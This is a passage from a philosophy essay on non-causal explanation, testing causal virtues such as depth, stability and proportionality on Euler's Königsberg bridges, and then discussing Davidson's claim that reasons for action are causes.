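Skow nevertheless defends Lewis's general view, but broadens causal information to include what it would have taken for something else to happen. His mathematical example is that there are always two points on exactly opposite sides of the Earth with the same temperature and air pressure. A theorem guarantees this, provided both quantities vary continuously over the surface. Skow concedes that the theorem does not rule out any causal histories. But we can infer from it that nothing could have prevented the match, and he counts that as causal information.

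Skow does not discuss Königsberg, but his theory extends to it easily. Suppose a woman tries the walk in 1735 and fails. Euler's argument shows that no change in her route, speed or determination would have helped, but that a change in the bridges might have. These are facts about what it would have taken for her to succeed, so the explanation is causal on Skow's theory.

*There May Yet Be Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)* argues that Skow's theory of causal explanation is too permissive. In Lange's version of this objection, every fact carries some information about causes. If a cat is on the mat, for example, we can infer that nothing is happening as a result of its being somewhere else. Euler's argument can therefore carry causal information without that information explaining anything.

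Skow considers a similar objection to one of his other cases and answers that he cannot separate what makes the explanation explanatory from what makes it causal. I think the Königsberg case allows us to separate them. The argument about pairs of bridges also explains why no continuous line through a drawing of the town uses each bridge once. It explains this equally well if nobody ever tries to trace such a line, in which case there is no event to have a causal history. Skow's theory covers only events, so the drawing is not a counterexample to it, but it does suggest that the argument's explanatory force does not come from Marta's causal history.

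Marta's walk also has a causal explanation. If she finished without crossing the eastern bridge to the island, that was because of the turns she took. Euler's argument explains only why she had to miss at least one bridge or cross one twice. Andersen argues in *Complements, Not Competitors* that describing what is being explained more precisely in this way often reveals causal and non-causal explanations that support each other.

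Calling Euler's explanation causal would also weaken the test for causal adequacy. If a theorem can make an explanation causal just by showing that the target was unavoidable, a critic can no longer expect a causal explanation to include a factor that produces the target. It seems better to keep the narrower meaning of "causal" and accept that some good explanations are not causal.

### What the target depends on

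Lange and Skow can agree that Marta's failure depended on how the bridges were arranged. The *counterfactual theory of explanation* builds on this kind of agreement. Reutlinger, who defends the theory, argues that causal and non-causal explanations both work by revealing counterfactual dependence, and he uses Euler's explanation as an example. In *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation*, Woodward (2018) arrives at similar explanations by loosening his own account of causal ones. He still requires an explanation to answer what-if questions, but he explores dropping the requirement that the answers describe interventions, and allowing general rules that hold for mathematical reasons. Lina Jansson and Juha Saatsi likewise argue that very abstract explanations have much in common with causal ones. Stefan Buijsman has applied the counterfactual theory to machine learning.

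Euler's argument does well by this standard, because it settles what would have happened in many other versions of the town:

| Change to the seven bridges | Bridges at island, north, south, east | Odd numbers | Is the walk possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 3, 3, 3 | 4 | No |
| Remove both island–north bridges | 3, 1, 3, 3 | 4 | No |
| Remove the island–east bridge | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 2 | Yes |
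| Remove one island–north bridge and the south–east bridge | 4, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | Yes, ending at the start |

In the third version, Marta could start on the north bank, cross to the island and back by the two bridges there, walk through the east to the south bank, and cross to the island and back again. The second version shows that having fewer bridges is not enough, since whether the walk is possible depends on how many land masses have an odd number of bridges.

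The town council could have made any of these changes, so they are interventions in the ordinary sense. A critic can ask for independent evidence that the bridges were arranged as Euler supposed, just as a critic of Darwin could ask for evidence of gemmules. The rule that connects the arrangement to the result is the non-causal part of the explanation. It is a theorem, so the critic can check its proof and whether it applies to the town, but it makes no sense to ask how it acted on Marta.

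In other cases, nobody could change the cited factor. A trefoil knot stays knotted partly because space has three dimensions, since in four dimensions someone could untie it without cutting the string. No one can add a dimension to find out. We know the answer from mathematics, and this is the kind of case for which it makes sense to drop the requirement of an intervention. (Whether such explanations can also be deep or proportionate, as causal ones can, is a further question.)

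### Explanations that run backwards

The height of a flagpole and the position of the sun explain the length of its shadow. We can use the same trigonometry to calculate the height from the shadow, but the shadow does not explain why the flagpole is that tall. Philosophers have used this example since the 1960s to show that explanations have a direction, which many of them trace to the direction of causation.

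Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, show that Lange's examples can also be reversed. If a mother has shared some strawberries equally among her three children, she did not have 23, since 3 does not divide 23. If Marta crosses every bridge in a town exactly once, then either none or two of its land masses have an odd number of bridges. Both arguments give good reason to believe their conclusions, but neither explains them. The town has the bridges it does because of decisions by the people who built it, not because of Marta's walk.

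Each reversed argument uses the same mathematical fact as the original, so its necessity cannot be what makes the original explanatory. Craver and Povich conclude that something non-mathematical must determine the direction of explanation. In the strawberry example, it is the fact that the children's portions come from the pile.

Lange has a possible defence, because he requires any ordinary fact in the explanation to belong to the task or arrangement that the question is about. He uses this rule to reject the claim that planets have elliptical orbits because the distances from each planet to two fixed points always add up to the same total. That property defines an ellipse, but it is not part of what we mean by a planet's orbit. Craver and Povich respond by moving the ordinary fact into the question. They ask, for example, why Terry does not have a trefoil knot in the shoelace that he untied.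 This question takes the untying for granted, and the answer follows from the mathematics of knots, but the mathematics still does not explain why there was no trefoil.

Craver and Povich also show that taking such facts for granted would turn ordinary causal explanations into mathematical ones. If we ask why a flagpole's shadow has a certain length, and take for granted the flagpole's height, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, only trigonometry is left to explain the length. Lange therefore needs a limit on what can be taken for granted, and an appeal to context does not clearly provide one. The objection succeeds against his claim about where these explanations get their force. The mathematics could still explain part of the result, and Craver and Povich think that most scientific explanations combine mathematical constraints with facts about causes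 or parts.

The counterfactual theory also has to deal with reversed cases. If we learned that Marta had completed the walk in Königsberg, we would infer that the bridges were not as we had thought, which makes the bridges seem to depend on the walk. Interventions show the actual direction of dependence, because the council can change whether the walk is possible by removing a bridge, but Marta cannot change the number of bridges by walking differently. The theory should therefore keep the intervention test wherever someone could change the cited factor, and drop it only for factors that nobody could change, such as the number of dimensions of space. It will then need another way to settle the direction in those cases, although nobody would say that space has three dimensions because trefoils stay knotted.

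### If 3 had divided 23

If arithmetic explains the mother's failure, and explanations show what their targets depend on, it seems we should be able to ask what would have happened if 3 had divided 23. On the usual account of counterfactuals, which Lewis helped to develop, we answer by considering the possible situations most like our own in which the supposition is true. But there are no possible situations in which 3 divides 23. The usual rules then count any claim about what would have happened as true, including both that the mother would have succeeded and that she would have failed. Because these claims are true regardless of their content, they cannot show that one thing depends on another.

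In 2017 the philosophers Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley argued that we can make sense of such suppositions. They suppose that 13 had 2 and 6 as factors as well as 1 and 13. They keep as much of the rest of mathematics as they can and let the change carry over to the things the mathematics describes, such as the years in a cicada's life. A 13-year cycle would then coincide more often with some predators' cycles, and the cicadas would not have had 13-year lives. Other philosophers have suggested making sense of such suppositions with *impossible worlds*, which are ways things could not have been.

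Whether the mother would have succeeded in dividing the strawberries depends on which truths of arithmetic we keep. Suppose that 3 × 8 were 23. If 8 + 8 + 8 is still 24, she would need 24 strawberries to give three children eight each, so she would still fail. If we change that sum to 23 as well, she would succeed, but then we must also change 16 + 8 or 8 + 8, and so on through arithmetic. To conclude that she would have succeeded, we have to choose which truths to give up, and it is hard to see what could guide that choice except the belief that divisibility explains her failure.

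The counterfactual theory can avoid these suppositions for events in the world. We can change the number of strawberries to 24 or the number of children to two, and use ordinary arithmetic to work out what would happen. The theorem connects each number with its result, and we never have to suppose that it is false.

This answer is not available when the target is itself a mathematical truth, because there may be no strawberries or bridges to change. *The Prospects for a Monist Theory of Non-causal Explanation* takes up Lange's challenge to show that the theory applies to explanations in pure mathematics. Anyone who wants a single theory of all explanation has to meet that challenge, but an explanation of why the mother failed does not depend on it, because she can try again with 24 strawberries.

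## Which causal virtues apply when no cause is cited

A mother who fails to divide 23 strawberries evenly among her children and then succeeds with 24 has learned that her failure depended on the number of strawberries, although arithmetic caused neither result. Philosophers have used this kind of dependence to define depth, stability, specificity and proportionality as merits of causal explanations. They defined these merits with causes in mind, so it remains open whether mathematical explanations can have them too.

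We can test whether a causal virtue applies when no cause is cited by replacing "causes" with "is what the target depends on" in its definition. The new definition should make sense and still separate better explanations from worse ones. It would fail to separate them if, for example, every mathematical explanation scored the same.

### Depth

In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) describe an explanation as giving the values of some variables, X₁ to Xₙ, and a generalisation, Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ), which together imply the value of the target, Y. The generalisation must give the correct value of Y for at least one intervention on these variables that would change Y. One explanation is deeper than another if its generalisation holds under a wider range of interventions, so we can use it to answer more questions about what would have happened if things had been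 different.

Suppose a stone takes three seconds to fall from a tower. Galileo's law, h = 4.9t², explains this by the tower's height of 44.1 metres, and it implies that a fall from 19.6 metres would have taken two seconds. But the figure of 4.9, half the stone's acceleration of 9.8 m/s², is simply a measurement, and the law doesn't show what that figure depends on.

On Newton's theory, a body at distance *r* from the Earth's centre accelerates at GM/*r*², where M is the Earth's mass and G is a constant. At the surface this comes to 9.8 m/s². At twice the Earth's radius from the centre, *r*² is four times as large, so the acceleration is a quarter of that, or about 2.45 m/s². Galileo's law would still give 9.8 there. Newton's theory also implies that the acceleration would be 19.6 m/s² at the surface of an Earth of the same size and twice the mass. It treats as variables the mass and distance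 that Galileo left in the background. Hitchcock and Woodward regard this as perhaps the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation.

The relevant range is of changes to the thing we are explaining, not of other things the theory covers. If we simply joined Galileo's law to the gas laws, the combined law would cover balloons as well as stones, but it would explain nothing more about the stone. The range also has to include situations very close to the actual one. Hitchcock and Woodward construct a formula that is right for a few scattered heights and wrong everywhere in between, and they compare it to a broken watch that is right twice a day.

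The only causal word in this definition is "intervention", and Hitchcock and Woodward are willing to drop it. The stability of planetary orbits, for example, may depend mathematically on the number of dimensions of space. Nobody can intervene on that number, but a derivation may still show what would happen if it were different. They suggest that we may then have "a non-causal explanation of some sort".

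In the Königsberg case, the immediate neighbourhood consists of versions of the town with one bridge more or one fewer. All four land masses have an odd number of bridges, and every bridge joins two of them. Removing any one of the seven bridges therefore leaves two land masses with an odd number and two with an even number, which makes Marta's walk possible. Adding a bridge between any two land masses has the same effect.

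The council could remove two bridges in 21 ways, and here the results vary:

- In 15 cases the two bridges have one land mass in common. Two odd numbers remain, and the walk is possible.
- In four cases they have no land mass in common. Every number is now even, so Marta can also finish where she started.
- In two cases they run side by side between the same land masses. All four numbers stay odd, and the walk is still impossible.

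Euler's argument gives the right answer for every town. Someone who had checked every route on a map would also know that Marta had to fail, but would have to start again for each new town. So one explanation can be deeper than another, and better for that reason, even when neither cites a cause.

Jansson and Saatsi (2017), in *Explanatory Abstractions*, use a similar comparison to argue that these explanations explain by giving what-if information and not, as Lange holds, by showing mathematical necessity. If we know only that the mother must mathematically fail with 23 strawberries, it is unclear whether we have an explanation at all. If we also learn that she would have succeeded with 24, we have a thin explanation, and if we learn the rule about multiples of three, we have a good one. The necessity is the same in all three cases, and only the what-if information increases.

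This is good evidence that an explanation needs the what-if information, but weaker evidence that it needs nothing else. A list of the numbers up to 1,000, each marked "yes" or "no", would answer the same questions as the rule within that range, yet the rule seems to explain the mother's failure better.

Emmerson (2022), in *Plumbing metaphysical explanatory depth*, extends depth to another kind of non-causal explanation. We might explain why Jeff Bezos is a billionaire by saying that anyone worth $182 billion is a billionaire, or that anyone worth at least $1 billion is. Emmerson argues that the second explanation is deeper because it would still apply if Bezos's fortune fell to $150 billion. But Bezos would still be a billionaire then, and Hitchcock and Woodward's test requires a change that makes a difference to what is being explained. As Emmerson words them, neither generalisation covers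 such a change, because neither implies anything about people worth less than $1 billion. Rewording the second as "all and only people worth at least $1 billion are billionaires" would solve the problem and make the second explanation clearly deeper.

### Stability

A generalisation can also fail because of changes to things it does not mention. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, uses "invariance" broadly to mean that a generalisation continues to hold under some relevant class of changes. *Stability* is invariance under changes in background conditions. The link between a bullet through the heart and death is stable because it holds in almost any circumstances. The link between missing a bus and getting married is much less stable, since missing a bus may lead to a marriage only if, for example, the next bus is late, a stranger is waiting at the same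 stop and one of them starts a conversation.

For a mathematical explanation, stability would mean that the target keeps depending on the cited factor in the same way when other conditions change. Every such explanation is stable in one respect, because the mathematics it uses stays true whatever else changes. Euler's theorem, for example, would still be true if the weather or even the law of gravity were different. The stability of the theorem itself therefore cannot help us choose between mathematical explanations.

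However, the application of a theorem can be more or less stable. If a cook mixes a litre of water with a litre of pure alcohol, she gets less than two litres because the molecules pack together more closely. One and one still make two, but volumes of liquid do not always add up. The number of strawberries stays the same when she tips them from one bowl into another, so an explanation that relies on addition is more stable for strawberries than for liquids.

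Euler's explanation applies as long as the bridges are the only way across the water. If a ferry ran from the island to the north bank, Marta could use it once and cross all seven bridges without repeating any. We could account for the ferry by counting each trip as an extra bridge, just as Newton's theory includes the mass of the Earth as a variable. Hitchcock and Woodward think that all the interesting differences in stability are due to variables that an explanation has left out. They also point out that holding under background changes is not enough to make a generalisation explanatory, because any true generalisation about falling stones still holds when the price of tea changes.

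### Specificity

Philosophers of biology use *specificity* in two senses. In the first, a cause is specific if many different states of the cause correspond to many different states of the effect. An old radio's tuning dial is specific in this sense with respect to the station heard, but its on-off switch is not. In the ideal case, each state of the cause corresponds to a different state of the effect, and for every state of the effect, some state of the cause would bring it about.

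Lewis called a closely related idea influence. As Goh (2020) explains it, one event influences another if the first could have happened in a substantial range of slightly different ways, and the second would have varied to match. For example, if a boy who broke a vase with a stone had thrown it a little harder, the vase would have broken slightly earlier and into more pieces.

Lewis's definition requires two distinct events. Mathematical explanations often lack them, because pulling down a bridge in Königsberg can be the same event as making the walk possible. Jansson and Saatsi reply that explanations in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense relate variables rather than events, and that two variables can describe different aspects of one system. Once variables replace events, the first sense of specificity can be understood without causes.

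The specificity of a mathematical explanation then depends on the question. If we ask whether the mother can share her strawberries equally, every number of strawberries gives one of two answers, and the explanation is about as specific as a switch. If we ask how many strawberries each of the three children gets and how many are left over, the explanation is more specific. Let *n* be the number of strawberries, *q* the number each child gets and *r* the remainder. Then *n* = 3*q* + *r*, where *r* is 0, 1 or 2. With 23 strawberries, each child gets seven and two are left. With 24, each gets eight and none are left, and with 25, each gets eight and one is left. The numbers of strawberries and the pairs of answers correspond one to one, so the explanation is as specific as any explanation could be, even though it uses the same arithmetic.

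In the second sense, a cause is specific if it has only one effect, or very few. Smoking is unspecific because it damages many organs, and a doctor would like a drug to be specific because she does not want side effects. This kind of specificity is not a virtue in explanations that cite no cause. Whether the mother can share her strawberries evenly among three children, set them out in two equal rows, or arrange them in a square all depends on there being 23 of them, as do endlessly many other facts. Every mathematical explanation is equally unspecific in this way, and nobody would think less of one for it.

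### Proportionality

The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else. The pigeon pecks at a scarlet tile. The tile's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, but citing it wrongly suggests that she would have ignored a crimson tile. Saying that she pecked because the tile was coloured wrongly suggests that she would have pecked at a blue one. A description of a cause is *proportional*, as "red" is here, when it includes everything about the cause that makes a difference to the effect and nothing else.

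We can describe the layout of Königsberg too narrowly or too broadly in the same way. "The town has seven bridges" is too broad, because if all seven ran between the same two banks, anyone could cross each of them once by going back and forth. "The island has five bridges and the other land masses have three each" is too narrow, since Marta would also have failed with many other layouts. "More than two land masses have an odd number of bridges" is right for any town in which a walker can reach all the bridges.

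Proportionality can conflict with depth. Imbert (2013) argues that making an explanation deeper in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense may mean adding irrelevant facts to it. Newton's explanation of the falling stone may be an example, since it includes both the mass and the radius of the Earth, although near the ground the time of the fall depends on them only through the ratio of the mass to the square of the radius. In Königsberg, the proportional description is that more than two landmasses have an odd number of bridges, but we need the full layout to work out what would happen if the council removed two particular bridges.

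Woodward's revised definition reduces the conflict. As *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* reports it, one choice of variable is more proportional than another to the extent that *the claims about dependence in which it figures* avoid falsity and omission. In the paper's example, a picture that weighs 32 pounds falls off the wall. Citing the exact weight seems to give too much detail, as with scarlet. But the explanation also includes a function that gives the result for other weights, so nobody will conclude that a 33-pound picture would have stayed up. Similarly, we can give the exact layout of Königsberg without misleading anyone if we also give Euler's rule. The detail then gives the explanation depth, and the rule shows which details matter.

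Franklin-Hall (2016) raises a more serious objection in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, arguing that standards like these favour explanations at the wrong level, either very finely detailed or so general that they are nearly vacuous. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when she sees grain. Then "red" omits something, "red or grain" is better, and the most proportional description might be "something that makes her peck". That explains nothing, for the same reason that we cannot explain why a flask cracked by saying that it contained something about to crack it.

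Mathematical explanations may do better here than causal ones. "The layout permits no such walk" would be a perfectly proportional but empty explanation of Marta's failure. Euler's condition covers exactly the same towns, but we can check it by counting bridges, without knowing who can walk where. Citing one description to explain the other is informative because it takes a proof to show that they always agree. By contrast, biologists can rarely prove that a description of a cause covers all the cases it should and no others.

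### Five dimensions of explanatory power

Ylikoski and Kuorikoski (2010), in *Dissecting Explanatory Power*, use a different list. They distinguish five ways in which one explanation can be better than another:

- *non-sensitivity*, or how well it holds up when background conditions change
- *precision*, or how exactly it specifies the target
- *factual accuracy*, or how free it is from falsehood
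- *degree of integration*, or how well it connects with other knowledge
- *cognitive salience*, or how easily people can follow and use it

They assess each of these five virtues by which what-if questions an explanation lets us answer and how much those questions matter. None of the virtues requires the explanation to cite a cause.

Euler's explanation has most of the causal virtues. It is more precise than it first appears, because it shows that Marta can cross six of the bridges without repeating any, but not all seven. It treats each land mass as a point, ignoring shape and size, but this introduces no error because walkers can move freely on land. It also connects with results about networks of every kind, and a child can follow it.

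Non-sensitivity needs more care because its definition leaves many pairs of explanations unranked. One explanation is strictly less sensitive than another if it holds up better under at least one change in background conditions and worse under none. Euler's explanation is not strictly less sensitive than the rival explanation that a gunman shot at everyone who tried the walk. Bulletproof clothing would undermine the rival and leave Euler's explanation intact, but a ferry would do the reverse.

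Keas thinks the five dimensions fit into his system. He treats non-sensitivity as roughly the same as depth, integration as similar to a theory's agreement with other well-supported beliefs, and cognitive salience as similar to internal coherence, meaning that the parts of a theory form a plausible whole. The last comparison is doubtful, because a long proof can be coherent but almost impossible to follow, and a theory patched with arbitrary assumptions may be easy to understand.

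A distinction in Saatsi's *Explanatory Power* (2022) shows why salience differs from the other virtues. Some of an explanation's power comes from its relation to the world, as with factual accuracy, and some comes from its relation to the people who use it, as with cognitive salience.

This bears on why the rule about multiples of three seemed better than a list of a thousand answers. *Mathematics and Explanatory Generality* (2019) argues that mathematics contributes to an explanation's generality only by making information about physical dependence easier for people to grasp. Jansson and Saatsi's treatment of Königsberg gives this idea some support. They consider only towns with four connected land masses and at most two bridges between any pair, of which there are several hundred. Someone could find out which of these towns permit a round trip by playing with models, and could then explain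 without graph theory why Königsberg doesn't. But the models would not show why a round trip is impossible in every town with an odd number of bridges at some land mass. Euler's point that each visit uses up two bridges does show this, and it seems to be a fact about walks, not merely an aid to thinking about them.

### Depth without causal adequacy

Keas holds that depth typically requires causal adequacy, and his example of plate tectonics fits that claim. Once geologists had identified convection currents in the mantle as a cause of the plates' movement, they could give a deeper causal history by adding other processes that contribute to it, which they could hardly have done before they found a cause.

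But Keas counts two things as depth. One is how far back a causal history goes, which requires a cause to start from. The other, from Hitchcock and Woodward, is the range of what-if questions an explanation answers. Euler's explanation has great depth of the second kind, although it cites nothing that produced Marta's failure. The case does not refute Keas, because his "typically" allows for exceptions, but it shows that the order of his virtues does not follow from the idea of depth, and that finding a what-if explanation deep is not enough to show that it cites a cause.

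His own example of the second kind is Newton on free fall, which also raises a doubt. Newton declined to guess what made bodies attract one another, and his critics, Leibniz among them, complained that attraction across empty space was no intelligible cause at all. Newton's explanation was deeper than Galileo's whether or not they were right. (On Woodward's theory they were wrong, because changing the mass of the Earth would change how things fall, and that is enough to make it a cause.)

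Keas could avoid the exceptions by relying on his remark that explaining a free particle's path by the geometry of spacetime might be causally adequate "in a broad sense". If that explanation is causally adequate, perhaps Euler's is too, and then depth still requires causal adequacy.

The virtue arguably still applies if "cause" is understood in the broader sense. In general relativity, matter affects the shape of spacetime. If the Sun were more massive, spacetime around it would have a different shape and a passing particle would take a different path. Since the geometry can vary, and this affects the particle's path, it is quite natural to call the geometry a cause.

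Potochnik also uses a broad notion of causal explanation. On her view, we can explain why table salt dissolves easily in water by placing sodium among the alkali metals, whose outermost electrons are all weakly held. This explanation describes a pattern without tracing the history of any grain of salt, but Potochnik requires the pattern to be ultimately due to causal connections. A critic can still object to the explanation by showing that the electrons do not have the claimed effect.

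The case against broadening causal adequacy far enough to include Euler's explanation is that the virtue would no longer be distinct from the second kind of depth. No causal connections make it true that a walker who arrives at a land mass and leaves again uses two bridges, so the explanation would count as causally adequate merely because its target depends on what it cites. The claim that depth requires causal adequacy would then be true only because "causal adequacy" had become another name for a small amount of depth. Scientists would also lose a useful objection. Kepler wanted astronomers to ask what could physically move the planets, but under the broader standard an astronomer could answer by describing the geometry of their orbits.

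Whether to broaden causal adequacy or say that it does not apply depends on the case. Broadening it does no harm as long as something could in principle change the cited factor and the change would make a physical difference to the target, as with spacetime in general relativity. Flat spacetime in special relativity is a harder case, because nothing in that theory can change its shape. When an explanation cites a theorem, it is clearer to say that causal adequacy does not apply and to judge the explanation by the virtues that do.

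| Virtue | What it measures in a causal explanation | Does it apply without causes? | Euler's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, as causal history | How far back the causes go | No | Has none |
| Depth, as what-if range | How many changes to the cause the generalisation covers | Yes | Very high |
| Stability | Whether the relationship survives changes in the background | Yes, for how a theorem applies, but the theorem itself cannot fail | High, if there is no other way across |
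| Specificity, as fine control | How closely many states of the effect match many states of the cause | Yes | Low, as the walk is either possible or not |
| Specificity, as few effects | How little else the cause affects | No | Cannot be scored |
| Proportionality | Whether the cause is described at the right level of detail | Yes | As high as possible |
| Causal adequacy | Whether the cited factors could plausibly have produced the target | Only if its meaning changes | Cites no producing factor |

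### What does not carry over

Production is the first causal virtue that does not apply. The odd numbers of bridges did not produce Marta's failure, since on each attempt her own choices took her to a place whose bridges she had already used.

The requirement that a cause come before its effect does not carry over either, although something like it may still hold for the ordinary facts in the explanation. The bridges of Königsberg were in place before Marta set out, and a layout that the council created a week later could not explain why she failed. But the walk was impossible as soon as the bridges were arranged that way. Jaegwon Kim's example of such a relation was Xanthippe, who became a widow the moment her husband Socrates died, however far away she was, and no signal had to reach her first.

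Kim suggested that we can still bring about the second thing by bringing about the first, but not the reverse. *A Defence of Manipulationist Noncausal Explanation* takes up this idea and argues that manipulation can reveal non-causal as well as causal dependence. That seems right for Xanthippe and for the bridges, but nobody can bring about a fourth dimension of space. Control is still central to explanation in some sciences. Ross argues that biologists choose which causes to cite by how much control they give over the outcome. Imbert regards control as a merit of explanations but not an essential one, and explanations that cite the dimensions of space give some reason to agree.

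Jäntgen, in *Facing asymmetry*, points out that theories which give up interventions need some other way to tell in which direction an explanation runs.

Jansson and Saatsi propose a way to tell which of two facts explains the other when neither is a cause. If we fix the number of strawberries at 23, we settle whether three children can share them equally. Fixing only that the children cannot share them equally leaves many possible numbers, such as 22, 23 and 25. So the number explains the failure, but not the reverse.

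The proposal works when many states of the cited factor lead to the same result, but not when each state leads to a different one. For example, if we know that each of the three children gets seven strawberries and two are left over, we can work out that there were 23. The proposal therefore does not help with the most specific explanations. This does not matter in the strawberry case, because the mother can add a strawberry and see the shares change.

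The direction of explanation can be hard to settle where nobody can intervene. Physicists often say that gravity weakens with the square of the distance because space has three dimensions, so gravity's influence spreads out over the surface of a sphere. By the same reasoning, gravity would weaken with the cube of the distance in four dimensions. The number of dimensions and the law therefore correspond one to one. In 1747 Immanuel Kant suggested the opposite explanation, that space has three dimensions because the strength with which substances act on one another falls off as the square of the distance.

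## Reasons given after an action

A woman who took a new job told a friend weeks later that she had done it for the higher salary. Her answer came too late to affect the decision, but it can still be correct, just as a historian can correctly explain a war after it has ended. The salary was on offer before she decided, and a wish for more money, unlike a mathematical theorem, is the kind of thing that could have caused her decision. It is less clear whether the wish must have caused the decision for her answer to be correct, or what her answer would be worth if it did not.

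### Justifying and motivating reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* defines a normative or *justifying reason* as something that favours an act in the judgement of a well-informed, impartial observer. A *motivating reason* is something that the person takes to favour the act and that guides her in doing it.

The same consideration can both motivate and justify an action. Alvarez (2008) gives the example of someone who eats more spinach because they need iron. But *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) points out that spinach is not a good source of iron. The belief that it is can therefore motivate people without justifying what they eat. Conversely, if the new job came with a generous pension that the woman had never heard of, the pension favoured taking the job but did not motivate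 her to take it.

Confusing a reason that could justify a decision with the reason it was made can conceal a wrong. Baum and colleagues imagine a manager called Herbert who turns down April, a Black woman, because of her race and gender. Suppose he then tells her, correctly, that another candidate had more experience. That might have justified choosing the other candidate, but April still has grounds for complaint because it is not why Herbert turned her down.

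### Davidson's argument that reasons are causes

In the early 1960s, many philosophers thought that reasons could not cause anything. As *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts, they held that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Donald Davidson did the most to overturn that consensus, with his 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes".

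Davidson took a reason to consist of two mental states. One is a wish, or some other favourable attitude, towards acts of a certain kind, and the other is a belief that this act is of that kind. The woman wants to earn more and believes that the new job will pay more. Suppose she also wants to live near her sister, and knows that the job is in her sister's city. Davidson's argument, applied to her, goes like this:

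1. She can have both reasons and take the job, and yet take it only for the money.
2. Each reason shows something good about the job from her point of view, so each would make sense of her taking it.
3. The reason for which she acted must therefore differ from the other in some further way. She took the job *because* she wanted the money.
4. We can understand this "because" as the ordinary causal one, and no other account of it is as good.
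5. So the reason for which she acted was a cause of her act.

Her wish to live near her sister could have produced the decision, but her wish for money actually did. The first three steps of the argument are hard to dispute. The fourth challenges Davidson's opponents to offer an alternative, so the argument is weaker if they have a good one.

One older objection was that a cause must be distinct from its effect, but we cannot say what someone wanted to do without mentioning the act. Davidson replied that causes and effects are events, and that whether one caused the other does not depend on how we describe them. In his example, a man flips a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. This is one act with several descriptions. His wish for light gives his reason for flipping the switch but not for alerting the prowler, although it caused the single event that was both. A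 wish to turn on the light can also exist without anyone turning it on, so the wish is not part of the act the way a contraction is part of a heartbeat.

*Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues against the fourth step. To explain why the woman acted on one reason rather than the other, Davidson has to add that the wish for money was the stronger motive, and a philosopher who denies that reasons are causes can say the same. This reply succeeds only if we can understand a motive's strength without thinking about causes. That looks difficult, because we naturally measure a motive's strength by what it gets people to do.

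### The climber who loses his grip

Ten years later, Davidson described a case that poses a problem for his own theory. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and believes he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens, and the other man falls. The climber's wish and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused his grip to loosen, but he did not let go for that reason, or even intentionally.

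Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. Bill Brewer says that the letting go does not depend on the climber's reasons "in the right way", and Davidson despaired of ever spelling out what the right way was. The case shows that a factor can be favourable, causally adequate and the actual cause of what someone did, and still not be the reason for which they did it. It does not refute the argument of Davidson's 1963 article, which gave only necessary conditions for acting on a reason, as *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, a set of lecture notes, explains.

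A promising repair requires the movement to depend on the details of the plan. If the climber had meant to let go with his left hand first, or after counting to three, a deliberate release would have changed accordingly, but his nervousness would have loosened his grip in the same way whatever he had planned. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke developed an account along these lines but saw a difficulty for it. A neurophysiologist might read a person's intentions from his brain and stimulate his nerves to produce exactly the movements he intended. Those movements would follow every detail of the plan, but they would arguably not be the person's own acts.

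In *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Keil defends Davidson's pessimism about finding a general answer to that question, and thinks that deviant chains are a problem for the causal theory. They are a problem for attempts to define intentional action by its causes, but they give less support to the view that reasons are not causes, because a causal relation can be necessary for acting on a reason without being sufficient for it.

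### Accounts that do without causes

Davidson was arguing against Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), among other works. Anscombe describes a man moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he says he is pumping water. Asked why he is pumping, he says he is supplying the house. The water is poisoned, so he may eventually say he is poisoning the people inside. Each answer describes the same act more fully, and none needs to mention an earlier event that made his arm move. Anscombe contrasts him with someone who knocks a cup off a table and explains that a face at the window made her jump. This explanation gives a mental cause of what she did, but not her reason for doing it.

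A fuller description can also state a cause, as when a doctor calls a patch of red skin sunburn. Anscombe's better argument is that the man knows what he is doing, and why, without watching himself or looking for evidence, which is not how people usually find out about causes. A defender of Davidson can answer that people may be able to report some causes without investigating them, and that those reports can be wrong.

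The philosopher Scott Sehon argues that a reason explanation cites the goal of an action, not its cause. On his view, to explain that the woman took the job in order to earn more is to describe what her behaviour was directed at. Sehon answers Davidson's challenge by asking what she would have done in other circumstances. If she would have taken the same salary in a distant city but refused a pay cut to live near her sister, she was aiming at the money. Deviant causal chains are less of a problem for his account, since the climber's trembling hands were not directed at any goal.

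Sehon's what-if questions are close to the ones Woodward uses to define causes. Sehon varies the agent's circumstances and leaves her wishes the same, but it is hard to see why she would respond to the salary in this way unless her decision also depended on her wish for money. If changing that wish alone would have changed her decision, the wish is a cause on Woodward's theory. So Sehon has a real dispute with someone who thinks causes produce their effects by something like a push, but much less of one with Woodward.

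Jonathan Dancy, in *Practical Reality* (2000), objects to treating reasons as mental states. The book *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) quotes an example from Alvarez in which John punches Peter because Peter has betrayed him. John's knowledge of the betrayal helps to explain the punch, but his motivating reason is that Peter betrayed him, not a fact about his own mind. Dancy goes further and holds that a person's reason is what he believes, even when it is false. If John believed that Peter had betrayed him but was wrong, there was no betrayal to cause the punch, so on Dancy's view the explanation cannot be causal.

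A causal theorist can accept most of this. John took the betrayal to favour the punch, and his belief in the betrayal caused him to throw it. Dancy's account is weakest in answering Davidson's challenge. Dancy says that the reasons people act on are the considerations in light of which they act, and that nothing more informative separates these from the other considerations they had in view. That may be true, but it gives April no way to find out which of Herbert's considerations was his reason. A causal theory does, because she can ask whether Herbert would have chosen differently if she had been white.

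The older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the causal view the dominant position. The view also has the advantage that experiments can test people's reports about their reasons.

### Identical stockings

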